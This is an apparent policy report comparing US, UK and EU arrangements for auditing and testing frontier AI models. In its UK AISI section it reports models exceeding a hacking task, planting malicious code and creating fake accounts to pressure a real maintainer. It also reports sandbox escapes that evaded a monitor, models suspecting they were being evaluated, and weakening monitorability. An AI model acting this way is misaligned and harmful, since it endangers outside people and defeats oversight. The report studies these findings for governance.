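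Publishing the six items would let outsiders check whether officials had followed their own rules, but not whether the tests measure anything useful. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow quoted in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, objects that the public "can’t scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Independent experts with security clearances would have to examine the questions and results, so the senators' question about whether such experts can take part is among the most important of the nine.

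## The September 2026 White House accord

While the federal framework was still secret, the White House released a second voluntary agreement in full. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and Trump posted it on Truth Social that evening. It is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he made it the government's official term by executive order the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

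The companies and the administration both needed to show the public that they were acting on AI safety. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The midterm elections were five weeks away. But Trump did not want new restrictions, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out making the government a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The accord suited both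 men because it made each company responsible for its own technology.

### The four layers of control

The text has fewer than 400 words. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its main commitments. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to set up four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do, and whether they behave as their developers intend, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
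2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also makes sure that someone fixes the problems they find.

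The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law later.

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. In December the White House listed SpaceX instead of xAI. The signatory is the same, because xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) explain in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

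### How it differs from the federal framework

None of the four layers gives the government access to a model. Officials cannot run tests under the accord, and the auditor reports to the company's board, not to them. A company could perhaps choose a government body such as CAISI as its "evaluator", but in December the signatories promised to "hire" an auditor, which suggests a private firm. CAISI has announced separate testing agreements with four of the signatories, but not with Meta or Nvidia.

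The accord is shorter than the federal framework but broader in some respects. It requires a company to monitor its models from training onwards, which is when several of the recent break-ins happened, whereas officials under the framework examine a nearly finished model in the weeks before release. The accord also explicitly covers biological and chemical dangers, and its four layers make no exception for open-weight models, which officials reportedly left out of the framework. But it has no tests of its own, and its four commitments do not cover trusted partners.

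The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no stated penalty for breaking it. "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" asked Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). He added that companies cannot simply dismiss such codes while calls for regulation are growing. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised its compliance but had no working controls may also face some legal risk.

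### The task force and the December deadlines

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Anthropic has some reason to worry about the group's neutrality because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

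Trump did not say what powers the task force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The task force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The period ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from that day. The task force also asked the President's council of science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. It told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Any punishment would probably have to come from an agency with its own legal powers, such as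 the Commerce Department.

The accord set no deadlines. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House announced five deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column of this table suggests evidence that would show a company had met each deadline.

| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence that would show it |
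|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of the team's head, its size, and whom it reports to |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The firm's name, confirmation from the firm, and the scope of the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A public document with dates for specific controls |
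| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | The standards themselves, with the date they took effect and the models they apply to |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board, which will check whether the company has kept to the accord | The date of the meeting, the members and their ties to the company, and a summary of what they decided |

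Only the roadmap has to be public, so a company could meet the other four deadlines privately and outsiders would have to take its word for it. The board deadline is also soft, since the White House's statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies only to "aim" for a meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and each company's roadmap will set the date by which its technical controls have to work.

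A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could then point out gaps while the standards are still in draft, but if it helps write them, it will later be judging its own work.

### Who signed and who did not

Nobody has published criteria for choosing the signatories. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft before a White House lunch, and Huang helped gather support among the guests. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. The companies therefore had a large part in writing their own obligations, and who could sign depended largely on who was invited to the lunch.

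Six of the more than 30 people at the table signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, although both companies develop their own models and had joined the 2023 commitments. Their reasons are not public. It seems unlikely that Microsoft, at least, declined because it dislikes outside scrutiny. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for independent assessment and mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which goes well beyond the accord. Amazon had called for "rigorous testing" less than two weeks before the lunch, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

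No small laboratory or foreign developer signed. Zuckerberg described the accord as one "that the whole industry could come to", but the White House met the same six companies in December and did not invite others to join when it announced the deadlines. Any developer could adopt the four layers without signing, but it would miss the meetings where the signatories plan to set standards, which may become law. A small company would have good reason to want to take part, because large companies could easily settle on a form of audit that only they can afford.

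### Supporters and critics

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances regulation with room to innovate, including on model safety. AI founders and investors were delighted, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. Their approval is weak evidence of the accord's merits, since they would benefit from light rules whether or not the rules worked. David Sacks went furthest, calling the lunch "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence". The 1944 Bretton Woods conference set up the International Monetary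 Fund and the World Bank, while the lunch produced a two-page document that included a page for signatures.

The strongest argument for the accord is that it can start quickly. If the companies keep to their schedule, all six will have outside auditors three months after signing, while Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law. Rugaber and colleagues note that some signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, so the accord should matter most for the companies that had done the least.

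Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. He is right that an auditor does not change who bears them, but "only" is probably too strong, since OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, although no law required it to. Still, a company may behave differently when a rival is about to launch. Eight days before the signing, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models, but the United States, Britain,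 France, China and Russia did not join them.

Even the signatories were restrained in describing the accord. Amodei called it "a start" and said how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

### Auditors that developers hire

Musk's joke resembles a serious proposal he had made two weeks earlier, that rival companies test each other's models before release (Abdullahi, 2026, *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan*). A rival has the expertise and a motive to find faults, but it would also learn a competitor's secrets, and it might go easy on a company that was about to test the rival's model. The accord does not settle whether a rival could count as independent.

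The accord does not define independence, an omission Desai (2026) criticises in *Schellman CEO*. It also does not say who is qualified to audit or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms like hers, but her examples are convincing. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Customers might then read a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

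The wording of the third layer makes this easier. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and controls can do that without being strong enough. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, has an alarm that sounds when the model contacts an outside address. The auditor tests the alarm and correctly reports that it works. A month later Heron gets out through a shared file system that the alarm was never meant to watch, even though the company kept its promise.

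The developer selects the auditor and presumably pays it, and nothing in the four layers stops the developer from dismissing it. Heron's auditor would have known while writing its report that if it pointed out the gap, the company could dispute the finding, narrow the next contract or find a more agreeable firm.

Company auditors face the same pressure, and American law tries to limit it. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors appoints the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work, so the auditor's job does not depend on the managers whose figures it checks. A company that changes auditors has to announce this within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. A separate regulator inspects the audit firms. Clayton should know these rules well, because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces many of them.

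The accord already has a board committee that could do the same job. Under its fourth layer, the committee receives the auditor's reports, but the accord does not give it the power to hire or dismiss the auditor. Adding that power would take little effort. The change would help less at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors.

Auditors also need to understand both how models behave and how to check a company's internal controls. Desai points out that people with one of these skills often have little experience of the other. The professional body for American accountants and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, have announced a joint service that combines both kinds of work and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Repeat testing matters because a company may change its model several times between annual audits.

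The auditor's contract will determine what it may publish. Nothing in the four layers requires anyone to release a report, or lets the auditor take a serious finding to the government if the board ignores it. A developer has good reason to keep the details of an unfixed weakness private, but much less reason to hide the auditor's name, what the audit covered and left out, or whether the auditor also sells the company other services.

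## The UK AI Security Institute's access to models

The British government funds UK AISI, so the institute does not depend on contracts from developers, which an auditor can lose by being too frank. UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. It still studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to UK AISI, and tested some of them before release.

### The first years, 2023 to 2025

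In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November he set up the institute and hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park, where several governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing models before and after release. A chair's statement recorded the agreement, but it was not binding and did not specify how much access developers should give or how early.

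Politico reported in April 2024, six months after the promises, that most of the leading developers had still not let the institute test a model before release, and that some people in the industry objected to separate testing in every country. The institute published its first results that May. They covered five models that the public could already use, which the institute identified only by colours.

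Access improved in June 2024, when the American developer Anthropic gave UK AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. The institute shared its results with its American counterpart under a memorandum the two governments had signed in April. The American institute did not sign its own first agreements with developers until August. From November the two institutes tested models together, starting with the upgraded Sonnet. In December they tested OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of the American institute's 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models.

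In 2025 the British government signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that included work with the institute, but none of the memoranda requires a company to give the institute access to its next model.

### What the institute receives and publishes

UK AISI's recent reports cover models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Developers take part one model at a time. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the institute tested OpenAI's Astra at the start of September 2026 but not Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The British arrangement does not give hospitals or banks early access to models, so nobody has to choose trusted partners.

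AISI gets much more access to models than a customer does. Its *Incident Report* describes "deliberately permissive conditions", which in the summer of 2026 meant models had open internet access and some safety filters were off. Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The detailed terms for each test are not public.

UK AISI sometimes protects a developer by withholding its name. The newest model in its December 2026 results appears only under the codename DERWENT. The institute is part of a government department, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to it. Section 41 of the Act exempts information that a public body obtained from others, if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. Section 43 protects trade secrets and commercial interests, unless the public interest favours release. As in the United States, a developer's own documents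 are therefore better protected from release than scores that the government's testers produce.

The security of the test systems matters as much as the law. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident in July 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The institute was ready to resume most testing around the end of September.

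The institute publishes far more about American models than CAISI does, in reports on individual models, technical papers and a regular survey of trends. The first survey found that testers could get past every system's safeguards in some way. But finding a universal jailbreak took them several hours, up from minutes in the previous model generation, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In June 2026 the institute released part of its testing software, which should help outsiders repeat some of the work.

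### Two tests from 2026

The July incident, in which agents acted against real people and organisations, began with a hacking challenge that required the models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute's security staff discovered the problem on 28 July, when they noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped its task in nine of its 43 runs, compared with one of 79 for the other models. Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code.

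The institute then recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models.

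An ordinary customer would probably not have discovered this. Normal safeguards might have blocked the hacking task at the start, and without the model's written reasoning, the testers would have seen the attack but not the model's stated justification for it. The open internet connection made the test more realistic but also exposed people outside the test to the model's actions. The simulation produced much of the same evidence without that risk.

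The second exercise concerned monitoring, in which developers use one AI system to watch another and stop it before it does harm. For AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), researchers had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor saw each model's actions but not its reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the least protected sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. It gives a rate of 32% for DERWENT and below 15% for earlier models.

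The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, which made up 64% of the total, so undetected escapes happened in about 16% of all runs (45% of the remaining 36%). The refusals also suggest that Anthropic had switched off the filters around the model but not supplied a "helpful-only" version. With one, the testers could have learned whether the model would also have escaped unnoticed in the runs it refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

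In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The testers could not have learned this from its final answers alone. The finding casts some doubt on favourable results from other tests, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.

The same report gives a reason to want deeper access in future. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. If models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, access to their written reasoning will be less useful to testers.

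### Why developers cooperate

As with CAISI, developers get expertise they could not easily hire. UK AISI calls itself the world's largest government team in AI safety and security research. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says experts from the NCSC and defence science agencies work closely with the institute.

The institute depends on developers' invitations to test their models, which could lead it to go easy on them. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) calls this access "a system of patronage". But the institute published its report on the July incident within a week of discovering it. In October, AISI (2026) named Mythos 5 again in a longer account of the model's failures, and Anthropic published its own analysis alongside it. Anthropic also let the institute test Mythos 5.2 before release, so the institute did not permanently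 lose access by reporting the failures.

That is encouraging, though the July incident would have been hard to keep quiet. It involved real people outside the test and a failure of the institute's own security, and covering it up would have risked a scandal. The incident is weaker evidence of how the institute would handle an embarrassing score that only it and the developer knew about.

The worry has more force when applied to what the institute withholds. A customer who reads that DERWENT escaped unnoticed in almost a third of its attempts cannot tell whose model it is. The institute has good reason to hide the name of an unreleased product, but that reason ends at general release, and it should then publish the name. When the government announced the first trends survey, it also praised "huge strides" in safeguards and said that protection varied across companies, but it did not name the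 companies that were behind. Omitted results are harder to spot than soft wording because outsiders have no full list of the institute's tests.

Developers can also show the institute a weakness without expecting a fine, because UK AISI is not a regulator. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It is not fully separate from regulation, however, because it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also works on AI policy, and it hopes that its advice on good practice could later inform formal standards. Since the institute does not regulate, a bad result has no automatic consequences for the developer, which probably makes the institute's findings franker but also allows the developer to do nothing about them.

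### When Washington goes first

Britain's access depends on the US government as well as on the companies. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations, the first time it had released a model without submitting it to UK AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported fears of a "protectionist" trend. Anthropic had neither explained the decision nor linked it to the July findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

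A likelier explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing models with partners, and called this the policy for "every new frontier model". This policy is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished with the model.

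The request probably harmed Britain less than the headlines suggested. The institute's riskiest cyber tests were on hold throughout September, so it could not have run them on Mythos 5.1 in time. Nor could it have run them in time on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which were released on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links these releases to the request. But the institute may have missed a chance to run less dangerous tests.

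In October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and developers could again give Britain early access. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The pre-release test of Mythos 5.2 suggests the report was right.

The federal framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it restricts sharing with Britain. No one has identified any legal force behind the September request, but few developers would ignore the White House so soon after the export controls on Anthropic. If the US again insisted on going first, the time UK AISI had for testing before release would depend on the launch plan. In the earlier example of Heron, American officials have the model from 1 March and trusted partners get it on 31 March. UK AISI would have six weeks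 before general release on 12 May if it received the model with the partners, but no time if Heron went straight from American testing to ordinary customers.

The US and UK governments tested Sonnet and o1 together in 2024, so it is possible to protect a model without making one ally wait for the other. American officials can still fairly argue that every extra copy or account makes a leak more likely.

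Governments can also share a model's findings without sharing the model. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says they told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that American officials briefed Britain's cyber agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency, like the companies, saw no immediate threat.

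Britain therefore got a serious warning through its cyber agency, rather than UK AISI, without needing early access to either model. But American officials decided when to tell Britain and how much. British banks rely on much the same cryptography as American ones, so any delay would have left them less time to prepare. If UK AISI had been testing the same models, it might have found the weaknesses itself, without Britain having to wait for a briefing. Still, replacing cryptography takes months or years, and telling more governments at the start would have increased the risk of a leak before anyone had begun replacing it.

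## The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, whereas a developer can refuse American or British testers without breaking any law. Developers can choose how to prove that they comply with the Act, and one way is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that declines to sign the code must still comply with the Act and show it in some other way.

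According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The code states, however, that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the benefit when it describes a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code complies. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information and for access to their models, according to the Commission's guidelines.

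### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. Those five were still listed, along with Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI. Some small firms had dropped off and others had joined.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It said at the time that it supported AI safety, but called the copyright rules an overreach and other parts of the code harmful to innovation.

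Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta does not seem to object to outside assessment itself, since it signed the White House accord, but no regulator enforces that accord. Nvidia and the large Chinese developers are also missing from the Commission's list, which does not record whether they refused or never considered signing.

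### What developers report to the AI Office

The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set deadlines for what signatories must send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules:

| What the developer sends | Deadline |
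|---|---|
| Its general plan for assessing and limiting risks | Five business days after the company approves it |
| A report on each new model | When the model goes on the market |
| An updated report on its most capable models | Every six months, with some exceptions |
| First report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure | Two days after learning that its model was involved |
| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days |
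| First report of a death | Ten days |
| First report of serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

In the model report, the company has to justify its decision that the risks are acceptable. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, the system prompt, and a general account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which makes it harder for a company to present only flattering ones.

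The AI Office receives the report too late to review the model before release. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later. In the earlier example of Heron, American officials have the model from 1 March, but the AI Office might first read about it on 12 May, when it goes on general sale. If some of the trusted partners were European, the report would probably be due on 31 March, when they got the model, because the Act treats supplying a model for commercial use in the EU as putting it on the market, even if the model is free.

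Companies may redact these reports only where national security law requires it. That exception could matter a great deal to American developers, because if the NSA classified its findings about Heron, the most worrying results might be missing from the European copy.

The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their plans and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercial secrets. The code's rules are public, unlike those of the White House's framework.

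The code has no scheme for trusted partners. It mentions limiting a model to vetted users as one possible safety measure, and lets the developer choose those users.

### Outside evaluators

Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test a model as well as testing it themselves, with two exceptions. The first covers a model no riskier than one already judged safe. The company has to show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and that nothing else about it materially increases the risk. A model that advances the frontier should not qualify. But the company can compare the new model with any model released before the code was published, unless there is reason to think the older model's risks are unacceptable. Some models may therefore avoid outside testing through comparison with an older model that the AI Office never examined.

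The second exception applies when a company has searched early and found nobody qualified. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why it had no outside evaluator. The rule is sensible while few people can do the work, but a company could also make its search fail by offering poor terms.

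To qualify, evaluators must know the relevant risk well, have experience testing models, keep their own systems secure and agree to protect any confidential information they need. They must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A firm that earned most of its income from one developer would fail this test, but it is less clear whether an ordinary fee creates dependence. The developer makes the initial decision about whether an evaluator qualifies and explains its choice in the model report. The AI Office doesn't approve evaluators beforehand.

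The code's access requirements are more demanding than anything NIST has published for CAISI. Where appropriate, evaluators should have access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, enough computing power and enough time, which for most tests means at least 20 business days. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission. A company can still use the code's terms "adequate" and "as appropriate" to argue for giving less access, and it can cite the security of its weights as a reason.

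After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of evaluators free access to their most capable models, again unless a model is no riskier than an accepted one. They must publish the criteria for choosing evaluators, so a rejected evaluator can compare its application with the criteria. A company may not punish evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

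### The Commission's power to test a model

The Commission's powers apply to developers whether or not they signed. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents, and Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can evaluate a model only if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can then request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to run the tests. In its request, the Office must give the legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the possible fine.

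The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where these are not sufficient. If a problem is serious, the AI Office can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it from the market.

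Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, while a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing it access to a model. A developer in Europe therefore knows in advance the maximum penalty for refusing, which Anthropic did not know when it declined to withdraw Fable.

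These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had amended the Act a few weeks earlier, but the best-known delays apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, puts those delays at 12 to 16 months and finds that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the bill was still under negotiation, noted that the delay would not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. Developers do have longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

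Article 78 of the Act requires everyone involved in enforcing it, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets such as source code. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and they must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. In Washington, a developer would have to get similar promises by contract.

### Incidents during testing

The Commission's powers are weakest before release, when American and British officials do most of their testing. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exemption became important because the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 happened during tests.

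The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It asked for more information in November. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

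Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures.

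The doubters seem to have the better reading of the exemption. It does not cover deliberate testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape from a closed test is hard to describe as deliberate testing. The Commission could answer that a company whose models are already on sale in Europe has a continuing duty to manage their risks, and that an escape is evidence of how well it manages them. That argument is stronger if the escaped model was later sold, or closely resembled one that was.

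OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, which calls for signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. Their voluntary promise may therefore cover more than the Act does. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so any part of the promise that goes beyond it may be unenforceable.

### Computing power or capability

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The American threshold is a classified score for hacking ability.

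Suppose a company trains a model called Plover, with 100 billion weights, on 30 trillion tokens of text. Plover is good at drafting and translating documents in all the EU's official languages, but poor at hacking, because the company removed most material about computer security from the training data. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For Plover that is 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost twice the European threshold.

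The company can do this calculation before it starts training, and can budget for outside evaluators and a model report. It may argue to the Commission that Plover is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but otherwise the duties apply. The NSA would have no reason to designate Plover under the June order. The company could guess this but would have to ask to be certain.

A small model trained mainly for hacking could produce the opposite result. With 40 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, it would take only 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Even if practice on hacking exercises doubled that, the total would stay below 10²⁵, yet the model might well exceed the NSA's threshold. The Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of users, but someone has to alert the Commission to it first.

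Training computation is a good early sign that a company may have duties, but a poor measure of danger. It becomes a worse measure as developers learn to get more from the same computation, or to copy a large model's abilities into a small one. A capability test measures something closer to what officials fear, but it can be run only once the model exists, and it covers only some dangers. A published computing limit is also easier to evade than a secret test score, because a developer can stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the limit.

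The European system is less crude than a fixed computing threshold, because the legal standard is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Reaching the computing figure only creates a presumption that a model meets this standard. The developer can contest that presumption, and the EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions. A similar arrangement could work with a classified test. Developers would have to come forward if their models reached a published computing figure, and what happened next would depend on the results of the secret test.

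Outsiders still cannot check the computing figure. In November a group of organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about computation and test results.

### Objections and the first year's evidence

While experts were drafting the code, industry lobbyists complained that reviewing a company's safety plan every six months would leave safety engineers writing redundant documents. The final code requires that review once a year, or sooner if something goes wrong, but companies must still update reports on the most capable models every six months. Smaller companies may submit less detail and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing.

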